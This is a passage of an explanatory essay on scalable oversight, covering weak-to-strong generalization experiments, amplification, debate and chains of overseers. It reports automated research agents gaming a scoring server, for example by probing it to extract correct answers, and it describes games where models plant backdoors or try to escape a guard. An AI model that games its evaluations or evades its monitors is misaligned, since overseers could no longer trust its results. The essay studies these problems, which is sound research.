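| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
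| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings |

The confidence method encourages the student to keep its own prediction even when the teacher's label disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly worsened results for smaller students, presumably because their own predictions were less reliable. The results on ChatGPT replies are the most worrying for the methods in this area, because developers use models of people's preferences to train chat assistants.

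A student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero. When the gap between teacher and student was large, students did move towards this, and their accuracy often rose and then fell before they had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR for ChatGPT replies, but identifying that moment requires the correct answers. However, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did.

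That last result may not hold when the teacher is a person. A language model has little practice predicting a smaller model's mistakes, but it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues also warn that the pre-training text probably contained good human answers to many of their tasks, whereas no text contains superhuman answers. They tested this second concern with images. They took newer models that had been pre-trained on unlabelled pictures and trained them on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier. The newer models still did much better than AlexNet.

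### Chess in several small steps

In chess, the PGR was decent when teacher and student were close in size and poor when they were far apart, which made chess well suited to trying bootstrapping. Burns and colleagues used two models of intermediate size. The smallest model labelled puzzles for the first of these, which was slightly larger. The first then labelled puzzles for the second, and the second labelled puzzles for the final student.

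An example with invented figures shows why this could help. Suppose the teacher solves 60% of the puzzles and the ceiling for the largest student is 90%. If a single step recovers a tenth of the gap, the student reaches 63%. Now add two intermediate models with ceilings of 70% and 80%, and suppose the three steps recover 40%, 30% and 20% of their gaps. The three models then reach 64%, 68.8% and about 73%. The share recovered shrinks in this example because each teacher falls short of its own ceiling, which widens the gap to the next one.

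In the experiment, bootstrapping raised the PGR, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off as it had without the intermediate models. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping produced only small gains on the language tasks and none on ChatGPT replies. A large gap had not lowered the PGR on those tasks, so there was little reason to divide the gap into steps.

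This process is simpler than Christiano's bootstrapping because no person takes part after the start and no teacher gets help from copies of itself. Each model passes its labels to the next, so the experiment tests whether several small steps are better than one big one, but it doesn't test amplification.

### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to automate research on this problem. They used a teacher with half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) and a student with 4 billion (Qwen3-4B-Base). The main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on test data that included examples from unfamiliar datasets.

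Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. They chose their own experiments and shared results and code. A server held the correct answers and returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted predictions. After five more days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

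The agents did better with starting directions. Without them, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they soon settled on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human result. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed order of work.

One of their simple methods, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller updates. Another method reached 0.93 by using the principle that a student that prefers reply A to reply B should still prefer A when their order is swapped. It searches the student's internal representations for a signal that is consistent under this swap, gives more weight to examples where the signal matches the teacher's labels, and then adjusts the student until its preferences are both confident and consistent. Much of the guidance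 comes from the student itself, and the teacher helps to determine which of two opposite but consistent sets of preferences is correct. This should work well if the student has already learned what people prefer fairly well, but a model's preferences can also be wrong even when they are consistent.

The comparison with the human researchers is not quite fair, since the humans were tuning existing methods and the agents were free to invent new ones. The score of 0.97 is also probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so could choose methods by their scores on the test data. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation.

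Agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests instead of judging them.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

The team had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that used them. A cap on submissions would have suppressed the tricks only if it were very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

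The researchers then tried two of the methods on other tasks, changing only their settings. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at checking code, because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on that task.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the technical report, the trial used a method that estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels. That method had a PGR of 0.78, so the best method seems not to have been tested at that scale. Anthropic nevertheless describes the method in the trial as the most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because Claude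 Sonnet 4 had to choose between A and B in a single token, and its preferences were then too weak to correct the labels.

Anthropic hopes a method that works across many fields could be used to train agents to judge vaguer kinds of research, which would be another form of bootstrapping. But nobody can calculate a PGR without correct answers, so a developer would have to choose a method using questions with known answers and trust it on the rest. The trial with Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method can fail to carry over from one model to another, even on a similar task.

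### Copying the improvement instead of the teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to learn from a weaker teacher. Ordinary on-policy distillation trains a student to match a teacher on text the student writes. This can make the student worse if it is already better than the teacher. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition and its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3%. After training to match the teacher, the student scored about 50%.

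The teacher had once been much worse, at 28.5%, and had improved through reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues therefore had the student learn only what had changed. For each possible token, they compare the teacher's probability after that training with its probability before:

shift = log(after / before)

Training rewards the student for tokens with a positive shift and penalises it for tokens with a negative one, while a further term keeps it close to its original behaviour. If that term has a weight of 1, training ideally multiplies each of the student's original probabilities by after/before, then rescales them to add up to 1.

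For example, suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher used to check its work 10% of the time and now checks it 20% of the time, while the student checks its work 30% of the time. Copying the teacher would lower the student's rate to 20%. If the student copies the teacher's shift instead, it doubles its weight on checking and multiplies its weight on carrying on by 0.8/0.9, raising its rate to about 49%.

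With this method, the 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. The score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had started more than 20 points above the same teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer took about four hours on eight processors. In another experiment, training a small model first and then transferring the shift took about half as long as running the same number of reinforcement learning steps on the large model itself, and produced a better large model.

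This is good evidence that a weak model's training can improve a stronger one. But the teacher had learned from mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, so the experiment didn't involve questions that nobody can answer. One could instead train a small model on human judgements and transfer that shift, but it would presumably include whatever the small model had learned about pleasing its judges. The shift is also unreliable for text that the small model would rarely write, because the model's probabilities for that text before and after training are both tiny and their ratio means little. Perhaps for this reason, training on longer responses gave worse results than training on moderately short ones.

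### Chains of overseers

In these experiments the student had no reason to resist its teacher. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one that is trying to get past it. They also asked whether a chain would help, where each model that passes oversight then oversees a slightly stronger one.

They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, called Houdini. Each model received an Elo rating for each role. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the chance that the Guard wins is

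1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The team then fitted lines relating these ratings to general capability, which they measured with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat replies. The table gives the calculated success rates, using the best number of steps for each game, when the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general capability. On an Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time.

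| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a story told by a third model | 9.4% |

In debate, a judge who picked at random would be right half the time, so debate's results are less impressive than they look. In every game, success generally fell further as the gap grew.

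An extra step makes each overseer's job easier, but the chain works only if every step succeeds. Suppose a model's rating in either role rises by one point for each point of general capability, and the final Houdini is 600 points more capable than the first Guard. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Steps | Guard 400 points ahead at equal capability | Neither side ahead at equal capability |
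|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 41% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 44% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 43% | 0.8% |

A few steps nearly double the chance of success if the game favours the overseer, but each extra step lowers it if the two sides are evenly matched at equal capability. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in that case, and their calculations suggest the same when Houdini has the advantage. A chain therefore can't make up for a method of oversight that only works when the overseer is smarter.

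It also matters which role benefits more from capability. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at fooling judges. In the backdoor game, stronger Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked rather than because they hid them better.

The team ran only games with one overseer and calculated the results for chains by multiplying the results of those games, which assumes that the steps are independent. If all the models in a chain share a blind spot, a backdoor that gets past one may get past them all. The Houdinis were also only following an instruction to misbehave, and the wargame tested whether a model could tell a convincing story about escaping. The percentages are weak evidence about real systems, but the condition for a chain to help seems likely to hold more widely.

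### Letting people do the generalising

A model trained on questions that people can answer may learn to give the best answer it knows, or it may learn to give the answer a person would give. These two kinds of model may look the same on all of those questions and differ only on the hard ones, where nobody can tell which kind they have. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes a scheme that doesn't rely on the model to generalise in the right way, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simpler version.

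Her example uses two sets of dog photographs. The first, D, is labelled by breed, and the task is to label the second, D′. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some of those in D′ are on grass. A neural network may learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky, which works well on D but fails on D′. A person would find this rule silly, even without knowing what a husky looks like.

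The scheme makes use of this by searching for notes, z, that explain the labels in a way people find plausible. The best notes maximise

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here prior(z) is how likely people think the notes are before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability someone who accepts the notes would assign to label y for photograph x, and the sum covers every photograph in D.

Suppose D has 100 photographs. One set of notes describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and people give it a prior of 1 in 1,000. The other describes it as a dog in a picture with a white lower half, and gets 1 in 1,000,000. With the wolf notes, people give each correct label a probability of 95%, and with the snow notes 99%. In natural logarithms, the totals are:

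| Notes | log prior | Fit to the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −6.9 | −5.1 | −12.0 |
| White lower half | −13.8 | −1.0 | −14.8 |

The wolf notes score higher, and someone who reads them will recognise a husky on grass. But their advantage in the prior is fixed, while the snow notes' advantage in fit grows a little with every photograph, so the snow notes would score higher if D had more than about 167 photographs. In Barnes's own example the two explanations fit equally well, so the prior determines which scores higher, however large D is. A good search might also find notes that give the wolf description and add that the huskies in D happen to be on snow. These would fit D about as well as the snow notes without misleading anyone about D′.

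People can't score every candidate or label every photograph, so models learn to imitate them:

1. People judge how plausible various notes are and how likely various labels would be if the notes were true. Two models learn to predict these judgements. (In practice, people would compare pairs, which is easier than giving a probability.)
2. A search looks for the notes with the highest total.
3. As the search moves to new kinds of notes, people judge some of those too, and the models keep training.
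4. People use the final notes to label a sample of D′, and a third model learns from them to label the rest.

Every model here works on the same kind of case it trained on. People use the notes to decide what D implies about D′. If their judgements obeyed the laws of probability, the result would be what a person would believe after studying all of D. The match between training and use protects the average quality of the labels, but, as with Hugh's occasional consultations, it doesn't rule out a disastrous error too rare to appear in the sample.

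In imitative generalisation, the notes have to be good enough for people to predict the labels from them. The seemingly simpler method of asking a model for a prediction and an explanation, and penalising explanations that sound suspicious, would do nothing to connect the explanation to the way the model reached its prediction.

Some researchers doubted that people are good judges of what is plausible, because science has so often shown our intuitions to be wrong. Christiano proposes helping the judges through amplification or debate, and the helped judges could defer to a neural network wherever they thought its assumptions were better than their own. Another worry is that thousands of claims in the notes might interact in ways that make their overall plausibility impossible to work out. The judges would at least not need an exact figure, because a search only requires them to judge whether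 a change makes the notes better or worse.

### Notes too long to read

A page of text may be enough to identify a few breeds of dog. A text containing everything an image model has learned about pictures would be extremely long, and Barnes finds it much less clear how to explain protein folding to a person at all. Christiano considers notes trillions of words long, and reading just one trillion words at 250 a minute without a break would take about 7,600 years.

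His solution is to replace the text with a model that could produce any requested word of the notes. He doubts that a long flat text would work and prefers notes arranged as a tree, in which each complicated idea is explained by slightly simpler ones, down to ideas that a person can read directly. People would then use the notes with the help of amplification or debate. For instance, two debaters could argue about a forecast and quote only the few relevant passages.

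People with such help could have their assistants look things up in D directly, so why do they need notes at all? Christiano replies that the aim is to do as well as an ordinary machine learning system, which has learned from all of D, and not merely better than people. Suppose someone asks whether a phrase sounds natural in a language known only from a million recorded conversations. The notes are supposed to record what is learned from going through the conversations once. Without them, a tree of assistants might have to go through all the conversations again for every such question.

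It also brings back the danger of a machine generalising from one set to the other, which the scheme was meant to avoid. This happens if the assistants learn to use the notes on D and then help people with D′. Christiano proposes training the assistants on both sets, or training separate assistants for each.

The notes could also be a neural network with written labels on its parts. One part might be labelled as a detector of dogs' ears, and the final output as "husky". Someone who trusts the labels can then use the network's vision without describing it in words. Even a blind person could classify photographs this way, whereas with written instructions they would have to go through each picture pixel by pixel. But the labels have to be true, and a snow detector labelled as a husky detector would fit D just as well. People would have to notice that its output depends on white pixels rather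 than ears or fur, and mark the notes as implausible.

Barnes calls imitative generalisation a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and *notes on learning the prior* also treats it as more an instructive idea than a complete plan. Nobody seems to have published an experiment with the full scheme. The nearest thing to evidence in Barnes's account is an anecdote about the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what the parts of several image models respond to. By looking through it, the people who built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

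A small trial would be fairly easy now. Language models could propose written notes about a set of labelled examples, and people who had never seen those examples could use the notes to label new ones from a different source. The trial could show whether human judgement filters out rules like the one about snow. But if people can read the notes in an afternoon, they might have been able to write them themselves, and the scheme is meant for cases where they couldn't.

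## What the process converges to

Bootstrapping, amplification and chains of overseers all repeat a step that is supposed to leave the learner slightly better than before. Three things decide whether the repetition leads anywhere useful:

- The first team has to improve on a learner that may know very little.
- Each later round has to gain more than distillation loses.
- The gains have to continue until the learner can do the tasks people care about, instead of levelling off below them.

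### Reachable policies and obstructions

In 2016 Christiano proposed a vocabulary for these questions. A policy is a complete rule for how to respond to any situation. If A is a policy that a fast model can carry out, A⁺ is its amplification by a person working with copies of A. A ⪰ B means that people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. A policy C is *reachable* from A if either of these holds:

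- A⁺ ⪰ C.
- Some policy B is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

The fast model must be able to learn every policy in the chain. If the model is a ten-layer neural network, for example, each policy must fit in one. In the permutation puzzle, a policy that computes third powers can reach one that computes sixth and seventh powers, and that policy can reach one that computes powers 12 to 15.

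An *obstruction* is a division of the learnable policies into a weaker set 𝓛 and a stronger set 𝓗, such that no amplification of a policy in 𝓛 is as good as any policy in 𝓗. If the loop can't reach some policy, there must be an obstruction, with the starting policy and everything reachable from it in 𝓛 and the rest in 𝓗. If an amplified policy from 𝓛 matched a policy in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would be reachable and would already be in 𝓛. Researchers can look for this division, as they can for the partition in the meeting-halfway game.

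Readers of Christiano's essay noticed that this definition differs from real training. It allows the chain to move to a worse policy, which might amplify better than a good one. A path can therefore exist that a training loop would never find if it always kept its best learner.

Christiano also described where the loop would end if distillation were perfect. He starts with a policy ∅ that never responds and amplifies it repeatedly to get ∅⁺, ∅⁺⁺ and so on. At every stage, we can replace the helpers with a description of how they work, until the description mentions only the person and the rules for consulting. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence approaches a fixed point Ω, which further amplification leaves unchanged and which is very similar to HCH. The limit therefore depends on the person, their tools and the rules for consulting, and a better learning algorithm can only bring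 the loop closer to it.

### A function nobody has time to ask about

Christiano gives an artificial example of an obstruction. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function f. You read the person a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and they tell you the value of f for that string, which is 0 or 1. Nobody can find out the value in any other way.

If each sitting lasts a day, a person can hear at most 86,400 digits. Let 𝓛 contain every policy that needs f only on strings of up to that length. Amplifying such a policy adds more people and copies, but each can still evaluate f only on strings within that limit. Because f is random, its values on short strings give no information about its values on longer ones. So no number of rounds can produce a policy that needs f on a string of 86,401 digits.

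How much the loss of f matters depends on what f represents. If its values are arbitrary, other random digits would work just as well. If f encodes what people would value after long reflection, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable at first. An agent that knows only that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control and don't want to fall behind competitors could learn the details later. A reader objected that an agent with a poor grasp of "terrible" could do a lot of damage in the meantime. The loss is worst if f helps a system make accurate predictions, because a system trained another way might learn f and outcompete the amplified one.

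Real skills can resemble f. Someone who has spent 20 years with patients may recognise a rare illness at once but be unable to explain how. If recognising it instead takes a week of observation, one-day sittings will not capture that skill either.

### Getting off the ground

A first improvement shouldn't be hard to get. In one of Christiano's simplest schemes, one copy of the learner reads a question and writes a hint, and a second copy reads both before it answers. The pair has twice as long to think as one copy, and the hint only has to help a little. A person who has a day to work and can consult a learner that answers in a second has a much larger advantage over the learner alone.

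It is less clear that the process starts to improve if each person may see only small pieces of a task, as in low-bandwidth oversight. *Universality and security amplification* accepts that such a process loses skills like translation, so that after enough rounds the group may be able to do no better than suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an impoverished overseer, able to respond only to the billion most common queries. In principle, a giant table of its answers could replace the person.

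The question is then whether enough lookups in that table could produce arbitrarily intelligent behaviour. If so, the overseer is universal, and the table contains what Christiano calls a core for reasoning. If not, the groups stop improving at some level. A universal group doesn't have to know everything. If it doesn't know French, for example, it has to be able to work out that it should find someone who does and learn from them.

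People as a whole presumably have such a core, since the set of all questions one person could ask in a lifetime would contain it. It is much less obvious that a small core exists, or that anyone would think to include the questions in it. Christiano estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand, and about a 50% chance that it would use a messy one learned from people.

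### When errors shrink and when they grow

Even after the learner starts to improve, errors can stop its progress. Suppose an answer needs three subanswers, each independently right with probability 0.9, and the person always combines them correctly. All three are right only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Suppose the next learner perfectly copies the person working with the current learner. If questions at the next level again need three subanswers from the level below, accuracy falls to 39%, and one round later to 6%.

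The person can ask three copies for each subanswer and take the majority. If each copy is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.9 this is 97.2%, and all three subanswers are right 0.972³ = 92% of the time. The amplified team is now more accurate than its helpers. Accuracy develops as follows if distillation is perfect:

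| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per subanswer | 90% | 73% | 39% | 6% | 0.02% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 92% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Majority of three, weaker start | 85% | 83% | 78% | 68% | 44% |

With the majority vote, the team is exactly as accurate as its helpers when starting accuracy is about 87.3%. Accuracy climbs towards 100% if it starts above this threshold and collapses if it starts below. The threshold would change with more votes or more subanswers, but one is likely to exist wherever a round both multiplies and corrects errors.

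Imperfect distillation raises the threshold. Suppose the new learner reproduces only 98% of the team's correct answers and gets everything else wrong. A learner that starts at 90% gains 1.8 points from amplification and loses 1.8 to distillation, so it stays about where it was. One that starts slightly higher improves, but levels off at about 97.4%. If distillation loses more than about 3% of the correct answers, rather than 2%, accuracy falls from any starting point.

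### Voting among agents that may be hostile

Christiano worried less about ordinary mistakes than about a helper that stops trying to be helpful. If ten helpers each do so with probability 1%, the chance that at least one does is about 10%, and one may be enough to spoil the result. He therefore proposed *reliability amplification*, a separate step that makes a policy more dependable at some cost in ability:

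1. Draw three agents from the learner's policy.
2. Let them discuss the decision, and have each propose an action.
3. Let each agent vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each of three agents is hostile with probability 1%, independently of the others. Two or more are hostile only about 0.03% of the time, so the main danger is a single hostile agent, which occurs about 2.9% of the time. If the other two can't tell good proposals from bad and the group chooses at random, the bad proposal wins a third of those cases, and the failure rate is about 1%, the same as for one agent alone. If they can recognise good proposals well enough to keep the bad one from winning in 90% of those cases, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%, so all of the improvement comes from that ability.

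This is harder than running a calculation three times, because many decisions have more than one good answer. Suppose an agent picks at random among 100 plans, 99 good and one bad. Three agents will usually propose three different plans, and if they can't agree on which are good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. Over a sequence of decisions, the agents also need a shared plan, or the group will depend on whichever agent's plan it followed first. The agents must also be about equally clever, because two friendly people are unlikely to outvote a hostile superintelligence if it can persuade one of them to side with it.

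The two kinds of amplification have to balance. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds 4 units of ability and triples the failure rate, and a round of reliability amplification costs 3 units and cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. Two of the former and one of the latter add 5 units and multiply the failure rate by 9/10, so the process can continue. In general, if capability amplification gains Δ′ and multiplies failures by R′, and reliability amplification costs Δ and divides failures by R, the condition is

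Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Christiano thought this "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". Without it, he expected cascading failures could make the whole approach fail. The problem is milder if the learner trains on ratings instead of copying answers. An overseer who gives a wildly wrong rating 1% of the time shifts an action's average rating by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a learner should still avoid anything very bad.

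### Copies that fail together

All these calculations assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely for copies of one model. If a learner always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, three copies will give the same wrong answers to those questions. Voting then doesn't help, and a team that needs three subanswers is again right only 73% of the time.

If the helpers again start at 90% accuracy, but half of their mistakes are shared and half are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time and the team about 84%, which is worse than its helpers. From this starting point, accuracy stops improving once only about 13% of the mistakes are shared.

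*Universality and security amplification* makes the same point about arguments. If a clever argument persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten. Voting therefore protects against rare lapses, but not against an input that reliably corrupts whoever reads it.

*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a set of research notes, describes a system called MAKER that took a vote among language model samples at every step of a task and made no error in over a million steps. Voting can therefore work on a very long task, but MAKER had a deterministic program to run checks. Where language models do the checking, the notes identify shared bias as the main limit. Developers could try to reduce this bias by using different models, wordings or ways of splitting a question, though models trained on much the same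 text will probably still share some mistakes.

### Workers who live for one day

Even a process without errors may stop too early. In Christiano's hardest test, people who have never come across calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and each of them works for only one day. The obvious approach requires at least one of them to understand the theory, but it may be impossible to teach it to such a person in a day. If so, the group would have to write correct sentences about relativity that none of its members understood. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem".

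Notes are of limited help. Suppose the theory takes 500 days of study, with each day building on the one before. Worker 200 can read everything that workers 1 to 199 wrote, but starts the day knowing only algebra. A brilliant teacher might shorten the course to 100 days, but each worker has only one. Adding workers doesn't help either, because one person has to take all the steps in order, and there are too many for one day.

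Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, posed a similar challenge in 2018. Each of his workers has only one day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the end of it. The workers have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks. The Hessian is a table of how the slope of the error in each direction changes as the network's parameters change. For a million parameters the table has a trillion entries, and the method uses information from it without writing it out. Yudkowsky chose this method because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use. He also ruled out the workaround from low-bandwidth oversight, in which the workers carry out the steps of a program they don't understand.

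He also gave an example of a loop that stops improving. In it, a network plays Go slightly better the longer it thinks, until it stops improving after 1,000 steps. A second network, trained to start with what the first one works out in 100 steps and continue from there, would reach the same limit sooner but not exceed it. The loop has no outside information about which moves win, whereas AlphaGo Zero got that information from the rules of Go.

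Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people, even working in short sittings, to converge eventually on good enough answers. He thought amplification could do things that seemed to him harder than inventing the method. He proposed to settle the matter by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

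But "thinking for a long time" could mean one person thinking for 500 days, who remembers the earlier days, or a chain of 500 people thinking for a day each, who have only the notes left by those before them. Yudkowsky conceded that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano would largely escape his objection, but he understood each sitting to be short because training needs so many of them. Longer sittings would help, since a month might be enough to learn basic calculus, but a month-long example takes about 30 times as much human time as a day-long one.

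### Copying someone who is still learning

Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay for IDA sceptics, makes a related argument about the learner in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. People have this ability, but language models usually don't. A model remembers nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developers have added some form of memory.

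Byrnes imagines a model trained to predict every move of another program as that program learns to play the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random moves and improves over a million updates to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model's own weights are then fixed, and it has to continue playing as the program would have. It can probably imitate a beginner or an expert, but to imitate the *improvement*, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight updates without changing its own weights. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and find the one that does the learning, but training a real network can find only computations that a network of its size can perform.

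In the same way, Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between, at least when the subject is absent from its training data. He suggests training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject to read. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because each idea in linear algebra depends on others and a network passes information through a limited number of layers. It can't make sense of eigenvectors in a late layer unless earlier layers have already made sense of matrices.

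Byrnes's critic replies that a model can write notes. It can put what its last layer computes into words, which then become input to the first layer at the next step, so the number of steps is no longer fixed. Byrnes answers that the notes are like more pages of a textbook, which the model has to understand afresh each time with the same weights. The critic thinks a model could learn, through reinforcement learning, to write explanations that suit the way it reads, and to try another explanation when one fails. Another participant found Byrnes's argument convincing for present networks but wondered whether a small change, such as feeding the last layer's previous output into the first layer, would remove the limitation.

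Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes and his critic argued about it. Byrnes's indirect evidence, such as mathematicians' view in March 2026 that language models had not produced useful new concepts, goes out of date quickly. His critic also argues that AI research may need few concepts as new as linear algebra once was, because so much remains to be done with existing ones.

The argument has less force against iterated amplification than against a model with fixed weights, because amplification changes the weights every round. Byrnes allows that a program that keeps assembling data and retraining a model might achieve continual learning, though he would credit the retraining rather than the imitation. Christiano's loop is such a program. But before the next model can be trained on a new concept, a team of a person and fixed copies of the current model must produce good answers that use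 it. If the person has time to learn the concept, the next model can learn from those answers, and progress is limited by how fast people learn. If nobody on the team can learn it in one sitting, the team has the same problem as the one-day workers.

Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. He combines this argument with Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's, and expects systems built by amplification to matter about as much to the arrival of superintelligence as search engines do. A commenter replied that a language model had probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, so Yudkowsky's argument may rule out things that models can already do. That is a fair warning against being confident about such limits, but the model was also trained by reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show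 what imitation and amplification can do alone.

### How hard a problem the ideal version could solve

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a much more optimistic picture of the ceiling. These are the main classes, from smaller to larger:

- P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.
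- NP contains the problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.
- EXP contains the problems it can solve in exponential time.

Researchers have not proved that P is smaller than PSPACE, but nearly all of them believe it.

Suppose a person can solve any problem in P, and training is perfect. A model trained to copy that person then reaches only P. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger proved that imitative amplification, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling can all reach at least PSPACE.

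For example, suppose two players take turns choosing left or right for 50 moves, and a simple rule then determines who has won. Finding out whether the first player can force a win might require examining 2⁵⁰ endings, about a million billion. In HCH, a person given a position asks two helpers, one for each possible move, which player would win after that move. If either answer favours the player whose turn it is, that player can win. Nobody has to do more than this, and the loop needs only about 50 rounds.

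Debate also reaches the same class. Two debaters play the game out once instead of exploring all of it, and the judge checks only that ending. If the first player can force a win, the debater on that side will win whatever the other does. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

Hubinger soon raised the figure for HCH in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which considers the version in which people exchange only short messages. Roughly, a person asked what a computer's memory holds at step t can find out by asking a helper about step t − 1. The questions stay short because a number with 50 binary digits can identify any of a million billion steps, but the chain of helpers is now a million billion people long. If each round of the loop added one step and took an hour, the loop would need about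 130 billion years. Versions in which messages can point to objects of any size can solve harder problems, and some can in theory settle every question that any program can settle.

These results rule out the simple objection that a group can't do much more than its members, but they don't predict what real systems will achieve. *AI safety via debate* calls its arguments "analogies only" and says practical machine learning is not expected to solve every problem in PSPACE. Hubinger notes that debate reaches a smaller class of problems if one counts only what the judge can verify without relying on perfect play. A commenter on his work pointed out, and Hubinger broadly agreed, that if real machines can't solve problems outside P, they can't play perfectly in these schemes either, so safety arguments that assume perfect play may not apply to anything we can build.

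Later work reduced what the debaters and the judge have to do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the debaters' computation as well as the judge's. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a version in which one debater states, step by step, how likely each next digit of a calculation is. The other accepts or objects, and the judge examines only the step in dispute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many binary digits of a debate the judge has to read. For any function that a circuit of s elements can compute, log₂(s) + 3 digits are enough, which is about 23 for a circuit of a million elements.

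The judge in these theorems differs from a real person. In Hubinger's, the judge is any polynomial-time procedure the developers choose, so it follows complicated instructions without error. The theorems don't cover how anyone would find the right instructions for an unfamiliar question, which is what the relay players and the one-day workers found hard. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead treat human judgement as an oracle that returns 0 or 1 for each question. The 2023 paper also allows random answers, as long as each is independent of the others.

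This leaves out the common human failing of being wrong in the same way every time. The correct answer to the large question is defined as what a procedure would return if it could consult the oracle. So if people consistently misjudge some kind of evidence, even a perfect debate will reach answers based on that mistake.

### Starting from a model that already knows a lot

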